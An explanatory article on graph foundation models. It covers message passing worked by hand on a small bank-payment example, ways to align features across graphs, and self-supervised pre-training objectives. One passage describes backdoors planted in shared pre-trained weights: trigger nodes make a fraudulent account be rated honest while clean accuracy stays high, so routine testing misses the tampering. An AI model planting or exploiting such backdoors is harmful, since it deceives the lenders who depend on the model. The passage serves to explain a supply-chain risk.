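# Graph foundation models: pre-training, transfer to new tasks, and supply-chain security

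## What graph foundation models are and why people share them

A graph foundation model (GFM) is a machine-learning model trained once on graph data so that other people can reuse it on graphs or tasks it wasn't trained on. A graph is a network of things, called nodes, and the links between them. The users of a social platform and their friendships form a graph, and so do the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The idea of a foundation model comes from language and image processing, where many applications now start from one large pre-trained model. In a survey of the field, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) date the graph version to after 2023. Before that, people trained a separate model for each graph and each task, and most still do.

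### Accounts, payments and three kinds of question

Three bank accounts, P, Q and R, and the payments between them form a graph. The accounts are the nodes and the payments are the links. P and Q have paid each other, as have Q and R, but P and R have not. A computer stores the links as an adjacency matrix $A$, which has one row and one column per account and a 1 wherever two accounts are linked. Each account also has two features, which are numbers that describe it: payments per day and the account's age in years. Stacking these numbers for all three accounts gives the feature matrix $X$.

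$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}8&1\\2&3\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

So P is a busy account that opened a year ago, and R is a quiet one that has existed for five.

Fraud investigators have worked with graphs like this for some time. *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (2019) treats people, firms and banks as nodes and their transactions as links, and sorts the methods by whether they detect fraud in a node, a link or a group of nodes. Graph learning tasks in general fall into much the same categories. Predicting whether account P is fraudulent is a node task, in which some accounts have known labels and the model predicts the rest. Predicting whether P and R will trade is a link task, because it concerns a pair of accounts. Predicting whether a network of accounts is a fraud ring is a graph task, with one answer for the whole network.

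The graph task suits molecules, since a chemist wants to know whether the whole molecule is toxic. Fraud rings are harder to handle this way, because a ring is part of a much larger payment graph and somebody has to decide where it ends. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a real dataset of this kind, Elliptic2, covering a year of Bitcoin transactions. Each node is a set of Bitcoin addresses that one person or organisation probably controls. The graph has 49 million nodes and 196 million links, and about 122,000 small groups of nodes are labelled. Only 2,763 of those groups are suspicious, meaning they connect an illicit source of funds to a legitimate service such as an exchange.

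The groups average fewer than four nodes, so each contains little information on its own. Two methods that used only the group scored 0.54 and 0.50 on a ranking measure (ROC-AUC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third method, which also used the surrounding graph, scored 0.89. The methods differ in other respects too, but Bellei and colleagues credit the surrounding graph for much of the gap. They had to leave out all node features because the data were too big for memory, so the 0.89 score is based only on the pattern of links.

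### One step of message passing, by hand

The standard tool for all three tasks is the graph neural network (GNN), which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. This is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it a general form. Each neighbour supplies a message, the node adds the messages up, and a learned function turns the node's old vector and that sum into a new vector. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, describe a simple variant in which an average does most of the work:

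$$h_v^{k}=\sigma\Big(W\cdot \mathrm{MEAN}\big(\{h_v^{k-1}\}\cup\{h_u^{k-1}: u\in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{k}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, and $h_v^{0}$ is its features. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $W$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and it is the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ makes the calculation nonlinear; a common choice keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

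Training would normally find $W$. For the example, set it by hand:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix subtracts the second number from the first and leaves the second unchanged. P's only neighbour is Q, so averaging their pairs, (8, 1) and (2, 3), gives (5, 2). Multiplying by $W$ gives (5 − 2, 2), or (3, 2), and $\sigma$ changes nothing because both numbers are positive. The calculation is the same for the other two accounts, except that R gets a negative number, which $\sigma$ sets to zero.

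| Account | Features | Average with neighbours | After $W$ | After $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 1) | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Q | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| R | (2, 5) | (2, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0, 4) |

A second round repeats the step on the last column, usually with a different $W$. Q's vector already contains information from R, so P's next vector will also depend on R, although P and R have never traded. Each round extends a node's reach by one link. Most successful models use only two to four rounds, because too much averaging makes all the nodes look alike, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026).

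The final vector is the node's embedding, and the part of the model that produces it is the encoder. All three tasks can start from the same embeddings. For the node task, a small classifier takes P's embedding and returns a probability of fraud. For the link task, one can multiply two embeddings entry by entry and add the results. This gives 8 for P and R and 12 for Q and R, and a higher score means a more likely link. For the graph task, a readout function merges all the embeddings into one vector, which a classifier takes as input. If the readout is a plain sum, that vector is (4, 9), regardless of the order of the accounts.

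A plain GNN gives two accounts with identical surroundings the same embedding, so their link scores with any third account are also the same, even if one is that account's direct neighbour and the other is far away. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Position* to argue that link prediction needs extra information about where the two nodes are relative to each other.

### When neighbours are unlike

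Averaging makes sense if linked nodes resemble each other, a tendency called homophily. The usual measure is the share of links that join two nodes with the same label. If P is fraudulent and Q and R are honest, one of the two links joins nodes with the same label, so the homophily ratio is 0.5.

In the table, P made 8 payments a day before averaging and Q made 2, a large difference and a useful clue. After averaging, the figures are 5 and 4, so P has nearly erased that clue by trading with an honest account. Bahi describes fraud graphs in which real fraudsters do this on purpose, linking themselves to legitimate accounts as camouflage, which makes a standard GNN perform worse.

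Low homophily doesn't always make a GNN fail. If fraudsters dealt with honest accounts in a regular way, a GNN could learn the pattern, and Bahi notes that researchers still dispute how much of the harm comes from low homophily itself. Mao and colleagues report a finding that matters more for graph foundation models: a single GNN can do well on graphs where similar nodes link to each other, or on graphs where they don't, but not on both. This is a problem for anyone who wants one model for both citation networks and fraud networks.

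### Why an ordinary GNN stays with its own graph

Because every node shares the same $W$, a trained GNN can process accounts opened after training, or a whole new graph of any size. Hamilton and colleagues tested theirs on protein-interaction graphs left out of its training data. But they claim this ability only for graphs "with the same form of features", and the example shows why.

$W$ has two columns because each account has two features. If another bank records a third feature, say the average payment, the multiplication is undefined and the program stops. It is worse if a bank records the same two features in the opposite order. P's average then becomes (2, 5), and the same $W$ and $\sigma$ turn it into (0, 5). This is roughly what R, the quiet five-year-old account, looked like at the first bank. The program therefore mistakes the busy young account for an old one without raising an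 error.

Mismatches of both sorts are common. *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* (Sato, 2026) gives the example of a citation graph whose first feature records whether a paper contains the word "language" and a chemical graph whose first feature records whether an atom is carbon. Even graphs from the same company can differ. The company that released Elliptic2 had released another Bitcoin graph in 2019, whose nodes were single transactions with 166 features each. The nodes of Elliptic2 are groups of addresses with 43 features each. Both graphs concern money laundering in Bitcoin, but a GNN trained on one cannot accept the other as input.

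Labels cause the same problem at the output end of the network, since the last layer has one output per class. Cora, a small citation graph widely used as a test, has 1,433 features and seven classes, while the shopping graph ogbn-products has 100 features and 47 classes. The task can also change even when the graph doesn't. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, point out that spotting fraudsters in a social network and predicting which users will leave it are both node tasks on the same graph, but a classifier for the first does not predict the second.

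Zhou, Li and Chen (2026) observe in *Graph Foundation Models* that practitioners often have to redesign the model, collect new labels and retrain from scratch when the domain, the features or the question changes.

### What the word "foundation" adds

A foundation model splits the work in two. In pre-training, its makers fit the weights to a broad collection of data, usually with a self-supervised objective, which means that the data supply their own answers: hide a link or a feature, and train the model to restore it. In adaptation, someone else fits the result to a particular task with much less effort. Bahi writes the two steps as

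$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ssl}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}),\qquad \theta_t=\mathrm{Adapt}(\theta^{*},\mathcal{D}_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ssl}}$ for the self-supervised loss, $\mathcal{D}$ for the broad collection and $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the data of task $t$. Adaptation may mean further training, or it may be as light as supplying a few labelled examples along with the input.

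A model trained on some graphs is useful on others only if something stays the same from one graph to the next. Language models can rely on words, but graphs in general have no equivalent, so the makers of GFMs look for a family of graphs that does. Molecules are the easy case because they are all made of elements from the same periodic table. Knowledge graphs are harder. They store facts as triples, such as a person, the relation "born in" and a city, and the usual task is to fill in a missing entry, but two knowledge graphs may have no relation in common. ULTRA, a model from 2023, handles this by building a second graph whose nodes are the relations and whose links record how they interact. It can then represent a relation that never occurred in training by using that relation's links to the others.

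Other models fix the task and let the graph vary, and a few aim to fix nothing. They all go by the same name.

| What stays fixed | What may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | The property to predict | DiG |
| Knowledge graphs, and filling in missing facts | Entities and relations | ULTRA |
| Node prediction | The graph, its features and its labels | GraphPFN |
| Nothing, at least in intention | The graph and the task | AnyGraph, Acacia |

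Even the most general models, in the last row, have limits that the label "graph foundation model" does not indicate. AnyGraph can assign nodes to classes, but Platonov and colleagues could not use it on tasks where the answer is a number. Acacia, which Sato published in September 2026, accepts any number of features and any set of labels without further training. It covers node classification, link prediction, clustering and the generation of new graphs. Sato does not list labelling a whole graph, which the fraud-ring question would require.

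### Are they "already here"?

Mao and colleagues subtitled their 2024 position paper "Graph Foundation Models are Already Here". In June 2026, Platonov and colleagues wrote that the term is "not well-defined in itself". They had found it used for models that work only on molecules, only on knowledge graphs or only on road networks, and for models that handle only one type of task (node, link or graph). They ask anyone who calls a model a graph foundation model to state what it applies to.

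The two positions are closer than they sound. Mao and colleagues say that no existing model transfers across all graph tasks and all domains, and that the field is at an early stage. They count narrower successes as "already here", and sort them into task-specific models, domain-specific models and "primitive" ones that handle a limited number of datasets and tasks. Bahi thinks that much of the disagreement is about how general a model must be to count as a foundation model. A model that serves several tasks on one fixed graph is a foundation model in a weak sense, and one that moves between unrelated domains would be one in a strong sense. Bahi finds that the narrow kind is established and the fully general kind is still missing.

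Still, Platonov and colleagues have a point, and it goes beyond how strict the definition should be, because researchers also disagree about the categories. Mao and colleagues classify ULTRA as task-specific because it does one job on knowledge graphs about any subject. Wang, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Towards Graph Foundation Models*, classify it as domain-specific because they treat knowledge graphs as a domain. Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, stretch the term in another way. They work at Meta, and their model assumes that the pre-training data and the later tasks come from one "data universe", such as the graphs of a single large company. They also suggest that a large language model is a kind of GFM whose graphs are simple chains of words.

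Wang, Wang and Fan wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose GFMs were not yet directly usable in the real world, but the newest models for node prediction have since outperformed well-tuned GNNs. That progress is limited to one row of the table, so the objection about the name still stands. Someone who has to approve a model learns very little from the label "GFM" and needs to know which graphs and features the model accepts, which of the three tasks it performs, and whether it needs more training before it will work.

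### Why people share them, and what can come along

Pre-training requires large graphs, and few good ones are public. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note that many organisations hold graphs with billions of nodes but keep them private. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) describes how privacy concerns leave transaction records scattered across banks, so that nobody, not even a large bank, can assemble the whole graph in which laundering would show. Computing power is more of an obstacle for some models than for others. Meta's model has 1.4 billion weights, while Sato trained Acacia in about a day on eight graphics cards. For a small lender with a few thousand accounts and a handful of confirmed frauds, the obvious choice is to download someone else's weights. Acacia's are free on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

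Anyone who uses a supplier's pre-trained weights also takes on whatever the supplier has done to them. In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) study backdoors planted by a hostile supplier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On a graph, the trigger is usually a few extra nodes attached to the target, or some inserted text. For example, a fraudster might open three accounts with carefully chosen features and have them pay account P, after which the model rates P as honest. Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants. If the trigger is attached to 200 fraudulent accounts and the model rates 180 as honest,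 the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A careful attacker keeps it as high as that of an untampered model, so the lender's usual accuracy test on ordinary accounts will not reveal the backdoor.

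## Making graphs with different features readable by one model

Suppose one model has to process two graphs. Cora, the citation graph from the previous section, has 1,433 keyword features per paper and seven subjects as labels. A bank's payment graph has 12 statistics per account, such as payments per day and average balance, and two labels, fraudulent and honest. Features can differ even between citation graphs. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the example of Pubmed, another standard test graph, whose 500 features per paper are weighted word frequencies, whereas Cora's features only mark whether a keyword is present.

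Giving the features a common meaning is harder than matching their sizes, which a program could do by adding 1,421 zeros to the bank's 12 statistics. The methods below differ mostly in where they get that meaning.

### Describe everything in words

A language model can embed both a paper's abstract and a written description of an account as vectors in the same space. *One for All* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to build a model from nine datasets, including citation networks, knowledge graphs and molecules. A template turns every node and link into a line of text. For a paper, the line contains its title and abstract. For a carbon atom, it gives the element, the atomic number and whether the atom is in a ring. A language model converts each line into a fixed-length vector, and a single GNN uses these vectors as node and link features.

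One for All also describes labels in text. For each question, it adds a prompt node, whose text states the task, and one class node for each possible answer, whose text describes that answer. The prompt node links to all the class nodes and to the nodes the question is about, which are one node for a node task, two for a link task, and every node for a graph task. After message passing, the GNN scores each class node and picks the one with the highest score. Adding a class only requires adding a node with a description, so the number of classes can change. This also allows zero-shot prediction, which needs no labels from the new graph. For example, a lender with no confirmed frauds could describe fraud in a sentence and use the model to look for it.

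This approach may not work well, though. In a two-class test on Cora, which the model had not seen in training, zero-shot accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of molecules tested against HIV, the model's ranking score was 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

It's also unclear how much training on one domain helps with the others. Liu and colleagues report that joint training beat separate training on most of their datasets, which suggests that some learning carries over between domains. But when they plotted the GNN's outputs, each domain occupied its own region, so the model may partly have learned the domains separately.

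One for All needs labelled graphs for training. *GraphCLIP* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) replaces those labels with summaries written by a language model. It collects a small subgraph by walking at random from a node and occasionally returning to it. The sentence encoder SBERT embeds each node's text, and additional numbers record the node's position in the subgraph. A large language model receives the same subgraph in a markup format and writes a summary, and training brings the embeddings of the subgraph and summary closer together. On a new graph, GraphCLIP can then compare a node's surroundings with a text for each class. It accepts only text-attributed graphs, whose nodes carry natural-language text.

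The bank's 12 statistics are a poor fit for either model. Platonov and colleagues observe that many real graphs have numerical and categorical features that are too useful to discard but that current language models can't process effectively. For example, "8 payments per day" and "80 payments per day" differ by one character, and a sentence encoder may well give them similar embeddings. One for All also cannot predict numbers, and its text encoder is another pre-trained component that someone could have tampered with.

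Text is the natural choice when nodes already come with it, as papers and product listings do. It is also the only method here that can classify nodes without labelled examples, because text can supply the meaning of each class.

### Squeeze the features to one size

Many graphs have no text, and some have feature columns whose meaning is unknown because an earlier model produced them. The usual method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the combinations of columns along which the nodes differ most and keeps a fixed number, say 50. A graph with fewer columns than that gets zeros in the remaining places.

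Nodes that were similar before SVD mostly stay similar after it. But the first column SVD produces might separate biology papers from computing papers in one graph, and large accounts from small ones in another. Platonov and colleagues note that the resulting spaces have the same number of dimensions, but the dimensions don't have the same meaning across graphs.

The makers of these models add learned parts to compensate for this. In *All in One and One for All*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a model without such parts on one graph where linked nodes are alike, then moved it to five graphs where linked nodes differ. The results were worse than without pre-training, an effect known as negative transfer. Simply pooling several training graphs was not enough to prevent it.

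The GCOPE model gives each training graph a coordinator, an artificial node with learned features. The coordinator links to every node of its own graph and to the other coordinators, so three rounds of message passing can carry information from a paper in Cora to an account at the bank. The hope is that training will give the coordinators features that reconcile the graphs. But each coordinator also puts any two nodes of its graph at most two links apart, which blurs the differences in distance that message passing normally preserves.

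Yu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *SAMGPT*, leave the graphs separate and adjust the message passing instead. Each training domain has a learned vector, called a structure token, for each layer of the GNN. The model multiplies every neighbour's vector by the token, entry by entry, before combining it with the node's own:

$$h_v^{l}=\mathrm{Aggr}\big(h_v^{l-1},\{t^{l}\odot h_u^{l-1}:u\in N(v)\}\big)$$

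Here $t^l$ is the domain's token for layer $l$ and $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product. If the token is (1, 0.1), the first entry of each neighbour's vector is unchanged and the second shrinks to a tenth of its value. Training can leave the tokens near 1 in a citation graph, where neighbours are informative, and lower them in a payment graph full of camouflaged fraudsters, so that neighbours have less influence. A second set of tokens, from earlier work by some of the same researchers, adjusts the features.

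SAMGPT has no token for a new graph, so it has to learn one from a few labelled nodes, partly by mixing the tokens it already has. GCOPE also needs training on each new graph. Neither method predicts numeric values. Both are hard to recommend because Platonov and colleagues found that they perform far worse than well-tuned GNNs, although in principle they suit graphs with anonymous columns and only a handful of labels per class.

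### Solve for the weights on each new graph

In the previous section, a GNN failed on a second bank's data because its weight matrix was tied to the first bank's columns. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, avoid this with a model called GraphAny, which calculates those weights afresh for every graph:

$$W=(SX)_L^{+}\,Y_L$$

$X$ is the feature matrix, and $S$ is an operator, a matrix that mixes each node's features with those of nearby nodes. The subscript $L$ keeps only the rows of labelled nodes. $Y_L$ has one row per labelled node, with a 1 in the column of its class. The plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the weights $W$ with the smallest squared error on the labelled nodes. If several sets of weights fit equally well, it gives the smallest. The predictions for all nodes are $SXW$.

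Take the three accounts again, with payments per day and age in years: P (8, 1), Q (2, 3) and R (2, 5). Investigators know that P is fraudulent and R is honest, and they want to know about Q. First let $S$ be the identity matrix, so that every account keeps its own features. Two labelled accounts and two features allow an ordinary inverse:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}8&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{38}\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

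Multiplying Q's features (2, 3) by $W$ gives scores of 4/38 (0.11) for fraud and 22/38 (0.58) for honest. Q scores higher for honest because its own features resemble R's.

Now let $S$ average each account with its neighbours, as in the previous section. The features become (5, 2) for P, (4, 3) for Q and (2, 4) for R, and the same calculation gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

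Q now scores 0.63 for fraud and 0.44 for honest, because trading with P has raised its average number of payments.

If the bank swaps its two columns, the rows of $W$ swap too and the predictions stay the same. A third feature adds a third row, and a third class adds a third column. So the formula handles both of the mismatches that broke the GNN. It can't say which of the two answers about Q is right, and that is the one thing GraphAny learns in training. It solves the formula with five operators, where $\bar A$ is the adjacency matrix scaled so that each row sums to 1:

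| Operator | What it gives each node | Reach in links |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Its own features | 0 |
| $\bar A$ | The average of its neighbours | 1 |
| $\bar A^2$ | That average, taken twice | 2 |
| $I-\bar A$ | Its difference from its neighbours | 1 |
| $(I-\bar A)^2$ | That difference, taken twice | 2 |

A small neural network then weights each of the five predictions separately for every node. If the weights on the two predictions for Q were 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture would be 0.26 for fraud and 0.54 for honest.

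The network receives only the squared distances between the five predictions, not the features or labels. For the two predictions about Q, the squared distance is 0.29. These distances don't depend on what the columns or classes mean, or on their order. They shrink as the number of classes grows, so GraphAny rescales them for each node until their spread, measured as entropy, reaches a fixed value. When Zhao, Zhu and colleagues left out this step, accuracy on new graphs fell as training went on.

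GraphAny therefore transfers a rule for weighing operators from graph to graph, and a small graph is enough to learn it. After training on 120 labelled nodes of the Wisconsin graph, GraphAny averaged 67% accuracy on 30 other graphs, about the same as GNNs trained separately on each. Training on a much larger shopping graph changed the average very little, which suggests that more pre-training data would add little.

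GraphAny needs labelled nodes on the new graph, and it assumes that a weighted sum of features can separate the classes. Training and prediction on all 31 graphs take about six minutes, compared with 19 for a standard GNN. It is a good first method to try for node classification when a graph has some labels and there is no time to tune a GNN.

### The limit on GraphAny's operators

In March 2026, Gutteridge, Bronstein (who also helped create GraphAny) and Dong showed in *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize over Architecture?* that this design has a built-in limit. The small network can only combine predictions from the exact set of operators used in training, and none of these reaches further than two links. This remains true on any new graph, however many labels it has.

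To show the effect, they built a graph of 1,000 nodes and gave each node a random number. Each node's label was positive or negative depending on the sum of the numbers at nodes about $k$ links away. With its standard operators, GraphAny performed close to chance for every $k$ above 1. It failed even at $k=2$, although two of its operators reach that far, probably because repeated averaging mixes the nodes at that distance with nearer ones.

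Adding the third and fourth powers of the adjacency matrix as operators didn't help on this test, and it lowered average accuracy on 25 ordinary datasets by about 5%. Operators that pick out nodes exactly two, three or four links away helped at those distances but not beyond, and they lowered accuracy on the ordinary datasets by about as much. Gutteridge and colleagues propose a different model, GOBLIN, which uses the labelled nodes of each new graph to choose its operators. It scored above 90% at every distance they tried, up to eight links.

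The test is artificial, and GraphAny's good results on ordinary datasets still hold. Gutteridge and colleagues argue that those datasets mostly need information from nearby nodes, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. A payment graph might reveal it, because stolen money can pass through four or five accounts before it reaches the one under investigation, and GraphAny cannot use the features of an account that far back.

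### Treat each node as a row in a table

Tables, such as those banks use to predict fraud, pose the same difficulty as graphs because each has its own columns and labels. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) handles this by taking in a whole dataset at once. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, trained on many synthetic datasets. The user supplies labelled rows as context and unlabelled rows as queries. Context rows exchange information with one another, while each query row draws only on itself and the context. The network predicts a label for every query in a single pass.

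The network infers from the labelled rows how the columns relate to the answer, so it doesn't need column names or a fixed number of columns. Predicting from labelled examples without changing any weights is called in-context learning.

To use such a model on a graph, one has to write the links into the table. This is how the three accounts might look:

| Account | Payments per day | Age | Neighbours' mean payments | Neighbours' mean age | Trading partners | Label |
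|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | fraudulent |
| R | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | honest |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | ? |

P's own 8 payments are still there beside its neighbour's 2, whereas plain averaging merged the two numbers.

G2T-FM, from *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models* (2025), and TAG, from *Bringing Graphs to the Table* (2025), both add neighbourhood statistics and numbers describing each node's position in the graph to a table of node features, then pass the table to an existing tabular model such as TabPFNv2 or LimiX. G2T-FM averages ten passes with different random seeds. TAG runs the model on many smaller samples of the table and combines a selection of the results. G2T-FM can predict numbers as well as classes, whereas TAG only classifies nodes.

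Neither model needs any pre-training on graphs. They bring to a new graph a general skill at reading datasets.

The method's weakness is that someone chooses the columns by hand. The tabular model cannot detect a pattern that no column records, such as money returning to its starting point after four transfers. *GraphPFN* (2025) builds message passing into the PFN itself, so that rows can exchange information along the graph's links as well as through the context. Platonov and colleagues found that GraphPFN beat both table-based models on six of ten datasets when none of the models had further training.

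Of these methods, a PFN is the best match for the bank with 12 statistics and a reasonable number of labelled accounts. It takes numerical columns as they are and doesn't assume that neighbours are alike. Its main drawback is that predictions can take minutes, while a GNN needs less than a second. This rules out uses such as approving a card payment while the customer waits.

### Read only how the relations connect

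Knowledge graphs differ in their relations. As the previous section explained, ULTRA represents each relation by its links to other relations. Wang, Luo and colleagues, who build on ULTRA, describe the four kinds of link it uses. Each fact has a head, a relation and a tail, as in "Curie, born in, Warsaw". Two relations can be linked because they share a head, because they share a tail, or because the tail of one is the head of the other. The last case counts as two kinds, since either relation can come first.

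If we add the fact "Warsaw, located in, Poland", the tail of "born in" is the head of "located in". A bank's graph might contain "account 17, held at, Leeds branch" and "Leeds branch, located in, England", where "held at" connects to "located in" in the same way. ULTRA learns one vector for each of the four kinds of connection, and those vectors apply to any knowledge graph.

To answer a query such as "Curie, born in, ?", the model places the vector for "born in" on Curie and zeros on every other entity, then passes messages along the facts. Each entity's final vector summarises the paths that lead to it from Curie, and a last layer turns that vector into a score. Because the messages start from Curie, two entities with identical surroundings can get different scores if one is closer to Curie. Mao and colleagues give this as one reason for ULTRA's success.

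ULTRA ignores node features, and they are hard to add afterwards. Wang, Luo and colleagues tried starting each entity with an embedding of its text, but performance fell, even after further training, because the features obscured the signal that marks where the query starts. Adding links between entities with similar text also lowered performance, and it fell further as the number of links grew. Their model, SCR, gives the entities most similar to the query a shared starting vector and brings in the features separately. It also turns ordinary graphs into knowledge graphs by adding a node for each label and a relation that means "is attributed with". A model trained only on knowledge graphs can then classify nodes in ordinary graphs.

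ULTRA is the right choice for filling in missing facts in a graph with many types of relation. It is of little use for a payment graph in which every link means "paid", because a single relation has no others to connect to.

### Keep to one domain

The simplest way to handle mismatched features is to avoid them, as models for molecules do. A bank can do something similar with its own data, even though its customers, accounts and merchants have different columns. It gives each type of node its own projection, a learned matrix that converts that type's columns into a vector of common length. If that length is 64, customers with 12 features need a 12 by 64 matrix, and merchants with 5 features need a 5 by 64 matrix. A shared GNN then processes the resulting vectors.

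This method keeps every column and its meaning, because training fits each matrix to columns that don't change. Meta's assumption of a single "data universe", from the previous section, is similar. But a new type of node, or a new column, has no trained weights. Platonov and colleagues say that models that train a small input module for each dataset can work well with further training, but can't predict in context on a graph they have never seen. The method is therefore best for an organisation that controls its own data and wants to reuse one model for many tasks. If an outside lender downloads such a model, the GNN's input layer won't fit the lender's data.

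### What carries over in the links themselves

Even with the features aligned, a model needs patterns in the links that hold across graphs. Mao and colleagues call the set of these patterns a graph vocabulary. They say it must give different things different representations and have room for new things, as ULTRA has for new relations.

The right vocabulary depends on the task. For labelling nodes, Mao and colleagues propose homophily and its opposite. For predicting links, they propose several kinds of proximity. P and R might trade because they share a partner, because many short paths join them or because their features are similar. Because these clues can conflict, Mao and colleagues want models to encode each one separately. Pairs with very similar features, for example, often have few neighbours in common. For labelling whole graphs, they suggest motifs, which are small recurring shapes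 such as triangles and stars. They cite work that found shared motifs in networks of neurons, food webs and electronic circuits.

They also show the limits of using structure alone with two standard datasets, ogbn-arxiv and arxiv-year, which contain exactly the same papers and citations. The task in ogbn-arxiv is to predict a paper's subject, and in arxiv-year it is to predict the year of publication. Papers tend to cite others in their own subject but not from their own year, so the same links show homophily for subject but not for year. No model can determine which case applies from the graph alone, so it also needs some labels or a description of the task. GraphAny and the PFNs have an advantage here because they process labelled nodes before they predict.

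In *GFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to motifs for a different reason. A standard GNN provably cannot recognise some motifs, so motifs are a poor vocabulary for it. The researchers instead propose computation trees, which record what message passing collects. For two rounds of message passing on the bank's graph, P's tree has P at the top, Q below it, and Q's neighbours P and R below that. R's tree has the same shape, so the GNN can distinguish the two accounts only by their features.

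The GFT model turns each tree into an embedding, then replaces that embedding with the nearest of a fixed number of learned vectors, the "words" of its vocabulary. Pre-training adjusts these words so that the model can rebuild the original trees from them. Node, link and graph tasks then all become tree classification, with an extra node at the top of each tree that connects the nodes the task is about.

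Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether trees are the right unit by building artificial graphs, some with similar motifs but different trees and others with similar trees but different motifs. Models transferred better between graphs with similar trees. They then used three real airport networks and three real networks of university web pages. For each of the six, they compared two possible graphs to train on, and the one with more similar trees always gave better accuracy. The gain was consistent but modest, from 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points. These comparisons provide little evidence about motifs, because every pair of graphs had a motif similarity above 92% by their measure.

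GFT's trees also do not solve the original problem of aligning node features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this crucial but outside the scope of their work. They use a text encoder for it, as One for All does, so the bank would still have to describe its 12 statistics in words.

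## Pre-training on large graphs

A bank with a million accounts may have only a few hundred confirmed frauds. Self-supervised pre-training can also use all the other accounts, by training an encoder on tasks such as predicting a hidden payment. The predictions are used only to train the encoder, in the hope that its embeddings will also be useful for other tasks.

Most of the training objectives in use date from 2019 to 2023. Deep Graph Infomax (DGI, 2019) trained a GNN to match each node with a summary of its whole graph, GraphCL (2020) compared altered copies of a graph, and GraphMAE (2022) rebuilt hidden features. Bahi describes others that predicted a node's number of links or its distance from other nodes. Researchers mostly developed and tested these methods on one graph at a time. Newer models often reuse an old objective unchanged. In *Beyond Feature and Structure Alignment*, Wang,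 Jin and colleagues (2026) sum the loss from an existing objective over all their training graphs, and note that other objectives would also work with their model.

### Hide a link and predict it

In masked link prediction, the program removes some links from the graph and draws about as many unlinked pairs at random. The encoder computes embeddings from the links that remain. A small network then turns each pair of embeddings into a score $s_{uv}$, and the formula $p_{uv}=1/(1+e^{-s_{uv}})$ turns the score into a probability. The loss is

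$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|E^{+}|+|E^{-}|}\Big(\sum_{(u,v)\in E^{+}}\log p_{uv}+\sum_{(u,v)\in E^{-}}\log(1-p_{uv})\Big)$$

where $E^{+}$ is the set of removed links and $E^{-}$ the set of unlinked pairs. The loss is low when removed links get high probabilities and unlinked pairs get low ones.

In the three-account example, with the same hand-set weights, the program removes the payment link between Q and R and picks P and R as the unlinked pair. P and Q now both average the embeddings of P and Q, so both get the embedding (3, 2). R has no neighbours left and gets (0, 5). If a pair's score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its two embeddings, both pairs score 10. The model is then almost certain that both pairs are linked, but it is wrong about P and R, which gives a loss of 5. No choice of weights can separate the pairs while P and Q share an embedding, so the model can do no better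 than give each pair a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.69.

Nodes rarely coincide like this in a large graph with many features. There the encoder learns which kinds of node tend to link, which should suit tasks such as recommending products or filling in missing connections. One weakness is that random pairs drawn from a million accounts are almost always far apart, so a model can reach a low loss by learning roughly which community each account belongs to. The objective is also, in principle, a poor fit for fraud detection. If fraudsters hide by trading with honest accounts, embeddings that make those trades easy to predict may well place the fraudsters among the honest accounts.

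### Compare two altered copies

Contrastive objectives start by making two altered copies of the same graph, for example by deleting some links in one and blanking some features in the other. The encoder processes both. Training then pulls the two embeddings of each node together and pushes the embeddings of different nodes apart. *SPR* (2026), which combines this objective with a reconstruction task, writes the loss as

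$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,q_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,q_j')/\tau)}$$

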